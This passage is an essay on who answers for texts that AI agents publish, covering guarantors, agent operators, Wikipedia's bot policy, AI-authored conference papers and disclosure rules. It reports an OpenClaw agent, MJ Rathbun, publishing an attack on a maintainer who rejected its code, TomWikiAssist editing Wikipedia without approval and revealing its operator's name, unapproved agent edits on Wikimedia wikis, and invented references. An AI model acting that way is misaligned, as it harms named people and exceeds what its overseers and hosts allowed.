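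As a further safeguard, some mathematical texts now come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which covers a related network problem, notes that OpenAI's models assisted with some proofs and with the drafting, and its authors released Lean files for their shortest-path results. Aaronson thinks this kind of check certifies correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

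Researchers can rely on a proof that has a Lean certificate even if nobody understands it yet. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean certificates. Those with certificates included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the results. Hosseini and colleagues had warned eight months earlier that AI might prove theorems that researchers could not check, and suggested that scientists might label such knowledge provisional. There is much less reason to treat a theorem as provisional when its proof has a Lean certificate.

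ICMJE wants an author to be responsible for accuracy, originality and integrity. Lean can check most of the accuracy, but people still have to answer for the other two. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. She found the paper "so horribly written" that she could not read it without help from AI. She complained that many citations were irrelevant, and that the paper relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not stand in the way. A Lean certificate does not help with any of these problems. It also covers only the formal statement given to the computer, so a person has to confirm that this is the same theorem that the paper states in words.

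Few of the texts that agents publish are proofs. Anyone who doubts a machine-checked theorem can rerun the check without knowing or trusting whoever posted it. Readers of the attack on Shambaugh could look up his 25% speed improvement on GitHub, but they had no way to check whether he had rejected the agent's code out of insecurity, and neither did the agent that made the claim.

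## The view that whoever runs the agent is its guarantor

Under the journals' rules, unreviewed text has no qualified author, because the agent cannot take responsibility for it and the operator has not read it. But medical journals also have a guarantor, who takes responsibility for a whole article, including other people's work. The operator is an obvious candidate to be the guarantor of an agent's text, because the operator gave the agent its instructions and accounts, can turn it off, and is often the only person who knows what the instructions were.

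### Where the guarantor came from

The role of guarantor originated in the fraud cases of the 1980s, when some co-authors of John Darsee and Robert Slutsky disowned the papers they had signed. *Authorship Matrix* (Clement, 2013) recounts that Darsee, who worked at Harvard and Emory, had published more than 18 full-length papers in cardiology. In May 1981 he admitted to fabricating data in one of them, and investigators later found fabrications in several others.

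ICMJE published its first authorship criteria in 1985, partly to stop researchers from giving bylines to colleagues who had done little. The criteria had limited effect. *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* describes a survey in which Shapiro and colleagues asked first authors from 200 papers in ten leading journals what each co-author had done. According to the 184 who replied, 26% of the people on the bylines had made no substantial contribution to conceiving, designing, analysing or writing up the research.

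Some editors thought the criteria were part of the problem. Horton and Smith (1996), in *Time to redefine authorship*, wrote that few authors of modern medical papers fitted the "19th century notion of taking full responsibility for every word". They announced a conference, which brought ICMJE's members and about 90 researchers together in Nottingham that June. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the American medical journal JAMA, proposed there that journals drop the word "author". Papers would list contributors and what each had done, and one or more people who knew the entire work well enough to defend it would act as guarantors. ICMJE only added a sentence saying that editors may ask authors to describe their contributions.

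Rennie, Veronica Yank and Ezekiel Emanuel set out the plan in full in 1997 in *When Authorship Fails*. The British Medical Journal adopted it that September for authors who wanted it, and its editor announced the change in an editorial, *Authorship is dying* (Smith, 1997). The Lancet had already started listing contributors but did not name guarantors.

### Why one person answers for the whole

Researchers can divide the credit for a paper by listing who did what, but responsibility is harder to divide because some errors fall outside everyone's part. A laboratory may measure its samples correctly and a statistician may analyse the figures correctly, even though the file that passed between them had the wrong labels. Each can truthfully say their own work was sound. Smith wanted a guarantor because there had been "too many cases of fraudulent research where nobody accepts responsibility".

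Smith disagreed with Rennie, Yank and Emanuel about what a guarantor does. In their plan, guarantors contribute substantially to the research and also "organise, oversee, and double check" it. He doubted that one person could double-check a study that combined molecular biology, statistics and economics. He wondered whether the guarantor might sometimes be the person who hired the researchers, even if that person had done little on the study. He compared the role to "ministerial responsibility", under which a minister answers for a department's mistakes, including those of officials the minister has never met.

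An operator who doesn't read the agent's posts cannot be the kind of guarantor that Rennie and his colleagues had in mind, since nobody can double-check a text without reading it. The operator could be something like Smith's minister. But Smith's guarantor can turn to contributors, each fully responsible for their own part. If someone questions the statistics, the guarantor can ask the statistician. An operator can only ask the agent, and an OpenClaw agent's explanation of an old post may be no better than a guess unless its files record the reason.

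### The BMJ's definition applied to MJ Rathbun's operator

BMJ currently defines a guarantor as someone who accepts full responsibility for the finished work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. The last two conditions match concerns that Smith (2001) described in *Maintaining the integrity of the scientific record*. Drug companies were designing and analysing studies without giving the named authors access to the raw data, and editors feared that these authors might not control publication either. MJ Rathbun's operator was in a better position than those authors, because no sponsor controlled the operator's access to the agent's blog.

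The operator failed the first part. They stayed anonymous and apologised only "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. They had told the agent only to be more professional, and Shambaugh quotes their comment on this: "I'm sure the mob expects more, okay I get it." Accepting responsibility after a text has gone wrong is better than never accepting it, but an operator who waits to see how a text turns out can claim the successes and disown the failures, as Darsee's co-authors did. Accepting responsibility means much more if the operator's name is on the site before the agent writes anything.

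The equivalent of a study's data for a blog post is everything that went into the post, such as the agent's instructions, the web pages it read and the model that produced the text. MJ Rathbun's operator presumably had most of this on the virtual machine at some point, but they didn't know when important lines of the personality file had changed, and wrote that they did "not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to publish the attack. Outsiders had no record of the agent's activity beyond its actions on GitHub.

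Keeping records is the easiest part of a guarantor's role for an operator to fulfill without reading any posts. The operator can have the computer save a dated copy of every message, every web page the agent opens and every version of its files. This has to happen at the time, because nobody can recreate those records months later. A full set of messages might also have helped this operator by ruling out the suspicion that they ordered the attack, but it would not have made the attack more accurate. Logs help an operator explain how a claim came about, but the operator still has to check whether it is true.

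The operator had the power to decide whether posts went online unchecked, and nobody could overrule them. If that power is enough to count as having "controlled the decision to publish", the operator met the third part. But they never made a decision about this particular post. This difference between having the power to decide and deciding on a particular piece rarely arises with a journal article, because a researcher who could hold a paper back would normally have read it. An operator could remove any doubt by having the agent save its posts as drafts until a person releases them. Once a post is public, the operator can only correct or delete it. MJ Rathbun's operator did neither, and the attack stayed online.

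So an operator who gives their name in advance and keeps logs could meet the first two parts of the definition, and could meet the third if the power to withhold a post is enough. But they still wouldn't be able to say what is in a post when it appears.

### A named human behind every agent

The attack on Shambaugh prompted Adam Schiavi, a bioethicist and intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins, to propose a similar arrangement for every agent that acts in public. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, he calls it "authorized agency". Someone first defines an "authority envelope", which sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. The envelope would have to specify which kinds of message the agent may send, to whom and for what purpose, because permission to "use email" would be too vague.

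A publicly named person, the "human-of-record", authorises the limits within which the agent may act and remains answerable for what it does, even if it becomes capable of acting outside those limits. This person must be an individual with real authority, not a team, and can pause or disable the agent at any time without being penalised by an employer. Everything the agent does must also be traceable to the person who authorised it.

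Schiavi wants to prevent what he calls "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying, "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it." He thinks that giving agents legal personhood would make this excuse official. He draws on "moral residue" in medicine, the sense of responsibility doctors still feel even after making a justified choice among flawed options. He thinks that ethics includes "owning what remains afterwards", and that only a human can do this when an agent has acted.

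MJ Rathbun's operator made a similar excuse without any change in the law, saying as part of their defence that they had not reviewed the post. If that defence works, operators can avoid blame by reading less of what their agents publish, which is the best reason to hold them responsible. Another reason is that the operator could have read the attack in far less time than Shambaugh needed to answer it.

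Schiavi's proposal would have given Shambaugh a person to contact on the first day. That person might not have known what the post said before it appeared, because the human-of-record approves the envelope and not each text. The human-of-record resembles Smith's minister in this respect.

### Whether the operator becomes a scapegoat

It may seem unfair to hold an operator answerable for things the agent was never supposed to do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents Elish studied, including a plane crash and a nuclear accident, the blame fell on the human operators nearest to the failure, which protected the technology's reputation.

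MJ Rathbun's operator could make a similar complaint. They had not trained any of the models, and the personality file was so mild that few people would have predicted an attack from it. One commenter on Shambaugh's post summed up the operator's defence as "I only pulled the trigger, but didn't look". Another thought the operator's part was more like leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The second comparison seems closer, because Shambaugh thinks the agent probably acted without instructions, but leaving the gun there would still be careless.

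Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, object to making even a human guarantor morally responsible for everything in a paper. They would hold a co-author responsible for misconduct only if that person took part in it, encouraged it, or knew of or suspected it and failed to act. By that test, the operator may not be responsible for the attack, if their account is true, but is responsible for what followed, because they kept the agent running after learning of the angry reaction.

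Helgesson and Eriksson argue, in part, that science depends on trust between colleagues, and that if a guarantor had to check every detail of everyone's work, collaboration would take so much effort that much of it would stop. This is a much weaker excuse for an operator. Researchers can reasonably trust a colleague partly because the colleague has a career to lose, and an agent has nothing comparable to lose. Requiring operators to check their agents' posts might also mean fewer posts, but that would be a much smaller loss than fewer medical studies.

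Helgesson and Eriksson also distinguish between being responsible, which means being at fault, and being held responsible, which a contract or a law can require of someone who did nothing wrong. This distinction answers most of the scapegoat objection. A guarantor can owe people an explanation and a correction for a post nobody could have foreseen, without anyone thinking the guarantor malicious. An operator who accepts the role in advance knows that it includes this obligation. The courts would decide whether the guarantor also owes damages for defamation.

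An operator may deny being at fault but be unable to prove it. Helgesson and Eriksson consider a rule that would hold all co-authors responsible for a fraudulent paper unless the evidence shows who was guilty. They see that it would encourage people to document their work, but worry about innocent co-authors who cannot prove they were not involved. The rule would be fairer to an operator, who decides whether the agent keeps logs and can easily turn them on.

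The objection is strongest when an employer chooses the operator. Suppose a company configures an agent and names a junior employee to answer for it. If the employee cannot change the agent's instructions and would get into trouble for stopping it, they are in much the same position as the people Elish describes. Schiavi's conditions prohibit this arrangement, since the human-of-record must have real authority and be free to stop the agent, but it would be hard to check from outside the company whether those conditions were met. MJ Rathbun's operator did not have this excuse, because they set up the whole project themselves.

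### Blame without credit

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues described another apparent unfairness, which they call a credit–blame asymmetry. People who use a language model deserve less credit for a good text than if they had written it themselves, but they can still deserve full blame for a harmful one. An operator who publishes unreviewed text is an extreme case, because they can claim little credit for a good paragraph they have never seen but, if operators are guarantors, must answer for every bad one.

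This is less unfair than it sounds, because credit usually requires skill or effort, while carelessness is enough for blame. Someone who lends a friend a car with bad brakes deserves some of the blame for a crash, but no credit for the friend's good driving. Likewise, in Rennie, Yank and Emanuel's plan, the guarantor gets credit for their own contribution but is accountable for everyone's. Operators may also get something other than credit from an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, got to run a social experiment and read the agent's blog.

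The asymmetry does more to discourage people from becoming guarantors. Clement complains that on papers with many authors, everyone can claim as much credit as they like and nobody feels much responsibility, so researchers are glad to have their names added. But an operator who signs an agent's posts gets little credit and may get a lot of trouble, so a selfish operator will stay anonymous. Asking for volunteers would therefore tend to produce guarantors for the agents that need them least. A website can avoid this by requiring someone to sign for an agent before it publishes, and Wikipedia has long had a similar system for simpler programs.

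### Standing approval on Wikipedia

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages automatically, such as by archiving old discussions or removing deleted categories from articles. Its operator runs it under a standing approval. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, treats a bot as needing no further human decisions once it is running. The policy sets stricter conditions for bots on the grounds that each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a human's.

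The operator must first apply for approval of a precisely described task. Other editors can comment, and a group of experienced volunteers usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes. An approved bot has its own account, which must be recognisable as a bot's and prominently identify the operator's account. Even after approval, the operator remains responsible for everything the bot does and for repairing any damage.

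Approval covers only the task described. If a bot has permission to remove deleted categories from articles, its operator has to apply again before the bot can remove deleted files. Administrators can block a bot that has no approval or goes beyond it, and many bots have a stop button. Operators must answer messages about their bots themselves, not through the bot's account. MJ Rathbun's operator instead told the agent, "you respond, dont ask me".

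Operators on Wikipedia can use a pseudonymous account instead of their legal names, provided that other editors can reach them and get a prompt and civil reply. This requirement is weaker than Schiavi's, and it shows that someone can be answerable to a community without being publicly identifiable. It works because the account has a history on Wikipedia and its owner could face sanctions there. The pseudonym "MJ Rathbun" belonged to the agent and had existed for less than two weeks when the attack appeared.

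The bot policy allows a standing approval to replace reading each text only for a narrow range of work. Unsupervised bots may not normally make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling mistakes. A program cannot reliably tell a misspelling from an unusual name or a quotation that preserves someone's error. Writing an unfavourable post about a named person surely requires at least as much human attention as correcting a word.

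There are two exceptions. An operator may run a context-sensitive task if they can show that it will produce no errors, for example because they have a complete list of the changes in advance. In effect, they can then check the text before publication. The community can also agree to let a bot run unsupervised, as it does with bots that undo vandalism at an error rate editors have accepted. The second exception is the better precedent for agents, because nobody reads the edits before they are published. But people can measure how often such a bot is wrong, and another editor can restore a page it has wrongly changed, whereas deleting an attack does not undo its effect on people who have already read and believed it.

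Standing approval can therefore replace reading when the operator can predict what matters about each text. An operator could reasonably give standing approval to an agent that posts the day's temperature from a weather station, since the operator can test the program and knows roughly what every post will contain. The instruction "Blog frequently" is much looser. It sounded harmless because the agent was supposed to write about code, but the agent's posts about its work came to include the people who reviewed that work. A narrower approval could have excluded posts about named people, or required the agent to save them as drafts. The operator would then also have needed to test whether the agent could recognise such posts correctly.

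Even a careful standing approval does not meet Cao's requirement that a person's own reasons shape the work as it develops. An operator who approved a class of posts in January cannot have assessed an argument the agent first made in February. A guarantor need not be an author in Cao's sense, so this may be acceptable for weather reports, but it is much harder to accept when the argument itself causes the harm.

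### An agent that did not apply for approval

In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor applied the bot policy to an agent called TomWikiAssist and blocked its account for running as a bot without approval. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude, had edited pages on AI safety and forecasting and created several new articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new pages recognised the writing as a model's on March 6, and the agent confirmed it when they raised the issue.

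The blocking editor later asked whether the operator, whom the agent had called Bryan, had told it to edit Wikipedia. TomWikiAssist (2026) writes in *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's blog, that Bryan "set a general direction" and the agent chose the articles. He did not review the edits before they went live and "learned about them the same way the editors did". This is a very loose standing approval. A proper application would have exposed the problem, because the operator would have had to describe the task precisely, and other editors could not have assessed "a general direction".

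It was simple to block the agent but hard to find someone to answer for its edits. The agent had volunteered its operator's full name, although Wikipedia has a strict rule against revealing editors' identities. Editors could not tell whether the name was correct or, if it was, who had broken the rule. A byline that an agent writes for its operator is weak evidence that the operator has agreed to anything.

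The named operator in this case was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that he told 404 Media he had thought "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could add it. He called the ban an "overreaction," objected to the editors' attempts to find out who was running the agent, and said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Because Jacobs was named, reporters could question him, which nobody could do with MJ Rathbun's operator, and they learned something about how much of the agent's protest was its own idea. However, being named did not make him accept the role of guarantor.

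Wikipedia's editors responded to such cases by tightening the rules for everyone. A guideline adopted on March 20, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, prohibits text from language models in articles. It makes limited exceptions for translation and for suggested improvements to an editor's own writing, which a human must review before they are used. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) quotes the guideline's proposer, Ilyas Lebleu, as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Under the guideline, a person must write the text of articles, whatever an agent's operator promises in advance.

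A system of approved bots also depends on operators coming forward. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents on its wikis. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers. The foundation found the edits through its own investigation, which focused on agents operated by OpenAI, and said only that it believed OpenAI had run the agents that made them.

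## The view that the agent should be named as an author

An operator who signs an agent's posts as guarantor gives readers someone to contact, but readers may also assume that the operator wrote the posts. Some researchers would therefore put the agent's name on its work. They mostly accept the journals' reason for banning AI authors, that an agent cannot take responsibility for a text, but they argue that a byline should also accurately identify who did the work.

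### The case for naming the agent

Suppose an agent chooses a research question, runs the experiments and writes the paper, and a professor reads it and sends it to a journal. The paper lists the professor as its author and mentions the agent only in a sentence about AI assistance. Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025), in *Project Rachel*, object that this happens even if the AI "does 99% of the work". They consider hidden AI authorship as wrong as human ghostwriting, because both mislead readers about where the ideas came from. Journals have tried for decades to get ghost authors named, so it is awkward for them to leave AI agents off the byline.

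*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) bases credit on "causal intellectual contribution", regardless of who wrote the final paper. An AI system would deserve substantial credit if it produced the main hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. An agent that only wrote up someone else's findings would deserve little credit. By this test, OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra might well deserve credit for the minimum spanning tree method, since it generated the main ideas.

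Software has no career to advance, but when an agent isn't credited for its work, a person usually is. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that without a clear record of what humans and AI each contributed, credit and money could become unfairly concentrated. A researcher who signs thirty papers written by agents would look far more productive than a colleague who wrote three, and a hiring committee could not tell from the bylines that agents had written the thirty.

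Bans may also lead people to hide their use of AI. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), authorship rules depend on honesty because nobody can tell afterwards whether a result was a person's idea or a machine's. A hidden watermark can identify a model's wording, but a person can rewrite the text, and a theorem or a design has no wording to watermark. A strict rule therefore mostly affects people who would have told the truth anyway.

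This is a good argument against relying on bans, but it doesn't show that naming agents would make people more honest. A researcher who hides an agent's work to keep the credit would lose even more of it by listing the agent as first author. Lifting the ban would help researchers who want to be open but have no accurate way to do it.

### Accuracy and answerability

Most of the disagreement comes from using one byline to show both who produced a text and who is responsible for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats credit and legal responsibility separately, and *AICID* (2026), which proposes identifiers for AI scientists, leaves open whether those scientists should be authors.

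The byline on MJ Rathbun's post attacking Shambaugh was probably accurate, but Shambaugh needed to reach a person and it didn't name one. If the operator had signed the post instead, Shambaugh would have had someone to write to, but readers would have thought a human had researched him and called him insecure. The site could have avoided both problems by stating that the agent wrote the post and that nobody had read it before it was published, and by naming someone to handle complaints.

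The contributor system that Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed in 1997 could fairly easily accommodate naming the agent. A paper would list the agent and what it did, and a human guarantor would take responsibility for the whole paper. ICMJE already asks authors to disclose their use of AI, so the remaining dispute is whether the agent's name belongs in the byline or in a note further down. The placement matters because reference lists and search results copy the byline and leave out the note.

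### A conference with AI first authors

Unlike journals that ban AI authors, Agents4Science, an online conference held on October 22, 2025, required every paper to have an AI first author and allowed humans as co-authors. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain that they organised it partly because journals' bans make AI's scientific ability hard to study and researchers often hide how they use AI. The conference's instructions describe the AI as "akin to a sole first author", responsible for the coding, figures and writing, while humans could suggest ideas, check the output and give feedback.

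The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each scored the remaining 253 on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48 papers. GPT-5's average score was 2.30, while Gemini's was 4.23. Gemini's review of one paper described it as "technically flawless", but the human expert thought its experiments were either unfinished or selectively reported.

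Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done, in one of four categories:

- **A:** humans did at least 95%.
- **B:** humans did between 50% and 95%.
- **C:** AI did between 50% and 95%.
- **D:** AI did at least 95%.

They chose a category separately for developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. This is much more informative than a statement that the authors used AI, and Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt something similar.

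Papers in category D at all four stages made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to have more human involvement. That may be true, but the percentages correspond to only about 59 submissions and 7 acceptances. A proportionate share would have been about 11 acceptances, and chance could account for the difference of four. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage, a broader group, made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%). Submitters also estimated the AI's part themselves, and they had some reason to exaggerate it because the conference did not accept work done mainly by humans.

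Several participants doubted that the agents could work alone. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed submissions, found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. She worried that technical skill could hide poor scientific judgment. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, had a better experience. She described her company's problems to ChatGPT and asked for ideas, one of which became one of the conference's top three papers.

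Agents4Science gave agents credit without testing whether they could answer for their work. It had no stage for authors to reply to reviewers, so no agent had to defend a claim. At the event, human co-authors presented the 14 highlighted papers.

### Made-up references and human checking

The organisers also ran an automated check on every reference. The program searched the web for the reference's title and other details, and flagged the reference if it found no match. It flagged nothing in 111 papers, or about 44%. The other 142 had at least one reference that might not exist.

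The program might flag a real but obscure article, and it would pass a real article that was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. Some authors described the second problem, complaining of references that were "hallucinated or only loosely related". The 44% is therefore a rough estimate of how many papers had no invented references, and it doesn't show how many had good ones.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors need to check references carefully. Some papers may have had no human to check them, because the conference welcomed work that an AI had written with no human input. But such papers can't explain most of the problem. About 59 papers were in category D throughout. Even if none of them had a human checker and all had at least one flagged reference, another 83 flagged papers would remain, and their authors reported a larger human role in at least one stage. Unless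 the program was badly wrong, many human co-authors either did not look up the references or missed the bad ones. An invented reference is one of the easier errors to catch, since a reader can search for the title.

Min Min Fong, an economist at Berkeley, and her team worked with an AI to study the effects of car-towing fees in San Francisco. The AI repeatedly gave the wrong date for the start of the city's fee waiver, and Fong found the error by going back to the original source. An agent that keeps repeating a wrong date is unlikely to correct it unless someone with a reason to doubt the date steps in.

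A human byline doesn't guarantee this kind of care either. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found about 300 papers with invented references at major conferences on language technology. Half came from one conference, EMNLP 2025, which accepted more than 100 of them for its main programme or secondary collection of papers. These conferences are far larger than Agents4Science, so the totals don't show which had the higher rate.

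Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, notes that the references ChatGPT 5.4 produces are almost all correct. That is good for readers, but a clean reference list may soon stop being a useful sign that a person has looked at it.

### An invented scholar named Rachel So

Monperrus and colleagues created an AI academic to find out how universities and journals would treat one. They called it Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". They considered an obviously artificial name, such as "AI Researcher", but expected that prejudice against AI would then reduce the attention its papers got.

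Journals and the established preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, would not accept an AI author, so the researchers put Rachel So's papers on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar could find them there without any editor's approval because it searches the web for files formatted like research papers. The researchers also gave Rachel So a Google Scholar profile.

Between March and October 2025, Rachel So published more than ten papers. The researchers generated the early papers with a script that used a tool that summarises academic literature, and the later ones with an agent running on Claude 4.5. They avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where errors could do real harm, and chose topics such as journals' AI policies and ghost authorship.

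On August 16, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a paper. The researchers declined on its behalf. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden became the first work to cite Rachel So. In November, the AI search engine Perplexity ranked one of Rachel So's papers as its top source on journals' policies towards AI-generated content. One citation in a student thesis is very modest recognition. The review invitation doesn't mean that the editor thought Rachel So's work was good, but the editor apparently believed that Rachel So was a person who could judge other people's work.

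Every paper stated that "Rachel So is an AI scientist", but readers saw this only if they opened a paper. The Google Scholar profile showed an ordinary human name and a list of publications, and a reference copied into a thesis would show the same name. The researchers think the student probably did not realise that Rachel So was an AI. They chose not to tell the editor, because doing so would have interfered with the experiment. They distinguish "formal transparency", meaning disclosure inside the document, from "practical transparency", which would let people recognise an AI author wherever the name appears.

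The wording was a problem too. "AI scientist" can also mean a human who studies AI, and the statement went on to say that "she focuses on the impact of artificial intelligence" on science. Someone could read the whole statement and think that Rachel So was a woman interested in research policy.

Project Rachel is weak evidence against naming agents in general, because the researchers chose a name that would pass as a person's. A byline such as "Rachel So (AI agent)" would have appeared in the search results, and the editor would probably have noticed it. This supports putting the disclosure in the byline, provided the name is plainly not a person's.

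The researchers want publishers to accept AI authorship, but they acknowledge that an AI cannot accept corrections or face professional consequences. They suggest distinguishing those who can contribute ideas from those who can bear responsibility. They made this distinction in their own article by crediting Claude 4.5 in the acknowledgments for drafting parts of it, reviewing the drafted text and taking full responsibility themselves.

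### The AI Scientist and Zochi

Two companies have each got a paper by an AI system through peer review, and they handled disclosure differently. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers. The team gave the system the broad theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and it produced the ideas, experiments and text. The team filtered its output at each stage and picked three papers to submit, but did not change any of the text.

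The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions. The researchers then withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the result, so the workshop never had to decide whom to name as the author. The researchers wanted to avoid "setting a precedent for publishing fully automated research" before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing it.

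Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the human team's own review found that the system had wrongly credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to its inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The company also says that reviewers who know a paper is AI-generated may be biased against it. Telling reviewers that some papers were AI-generated, without identifying which, was a reasonable way to address this. Sakana AI has since reported that it watermarks all its AI-generated papers so that readers know they are AI-generated.

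The other system is Zochi, made by the company Intology. Its paper on the security of language models appeared in the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which had accepted about 21% of submissions the year before. Intology reports that humans specified only the general research area, and that Zochi chose the approach, designed and ran the experiments, and wrote the paper, apart from the figures and minor corrections.

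Intology nevertheless kept humans as the authors, and recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgments. Its staff checked all the results and code before submission, and they wrote the replies to reviewers without using Zochi. The company's claim that Zochi was the first AI to "independently" pass peer review at such a conference is therefore somewhat overstated, since responding to reviewers is part of peer review. The announcement doesn't mention any arrangement to tell ACL's reviewers how the paper was produced.

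Zochi's human authors, like the researchers who posted the minimum spanning tree method, can answer for a paper whose main ideas were not theirs. Readers who look only at the byline will overestimate what these people did, but anyone who finds an error can write to a person who has already checked the code.

Both companies had a commercial reason to disclose AI authorship, because it made the papers newsworthy. Intology used the same announcement to invite people to sign up for its product. A researcher who wants a promotion has an incentive not to disclose it, so these examples are weak evidence of how often people disclose AI use when doing so might hurt them.

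### How far people disclose AI use

In experiments reported in a 2024 article, Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people often claimed authorship of AI-generated text even though they did not feel that they owned it. The researchers named this the "AI ghostwriter effect". Models have improved a great deal since then, but the participants' reason for not disclosing their use may not have changed.

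Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, attributes such behaviour to the harm disclosure can do to a person's reputation. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate but were reluctant to discuss it with colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. If everyone hides their methods and sees only other people's finished work, a person who admits to using AI looks worse than colleagues who use it without saying so. Ye calls this a "dark forest of effort".

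Measuring how often authors declare AI use when a journal or conference requires it is hard, because it means comparing their declarations with what they actually did. Detection software gives only a partial answer. Pangram Labs scanned 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and its software rated 1% of them as fully AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI text, according to daily.dev's summary of a report in *Nature*. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, says the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and requires authors to explain how they used AI. If the software was right, around 195 papers broke the ban on purely AI-written work. Its figures don't show how many authors explained their AI use as required, and Sui concedes that conferences usually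 cannot detect AI text reliably.

Even an honest disclosure of AI use can omit whether a person can defend the work. Ye compares two peer reviewers who use AI. One forms an opinion of the paper and has a model improve the wording. The other submits objections that a model wrote and cannot defend them. Both could truthfully tick the same disclosure box. Ye argues that institutions should worry less about whether someone used AI and more about "unowned judgment", a claim or decision that nobody is prepared to stand behind. They could identify the judgments that matter most, such as a reviewer's recommendation, and require a person to be able to explain and defend each one.

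Xexéo similarly criticizes statements such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript", which he calls "often true but weak". He proposes that authors separately describe, among other things, how AI generated the text, how somebody evaluated it, and whether records of the process exist. An operator who logs everything an agent does but reads none of its posts could report thorough records but no evaluation. In March 2026, Brazil's national research council adopted a policy that requires researchers to name the AI tool and its purpose, which is more than many journals ask for. The policy also makes authors responsible for the content, but naming a tool and its purpose doesn't tell readers whether anyone checked the result.

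In MJ Rathbun's case, too, people on GitHub could find out that an AI had written the attack, but not who would take it down.

### New rules at preprint servers in 2026

The preprint server arXiv, which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use heavily, has kept human authors. In 2026 it announced that people who submit unchecked output from a language model could lose the right to submit for a year. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that do not exist or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in posts quoted by Research Information that an author who signs a paper "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however they produced them.

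arXiv penalizes authors for failing to read what they submit, which addresses the problem of unreviewed text more directly than a ban on AI would. But it can only punish authors whose papers contain an obvious sign that they weren't checked. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts approved of the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, arXiv will catch fewer of these authors.

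On October 1, arXiv also limited how much each person can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI, people could only write papers so fast, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted far more than the rest. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The limit is temporary, and authors may still use AI as a tool. By contrast, openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reports that its biology and medicine servers have seen more AI-assisted papers but not yet a "deluge".

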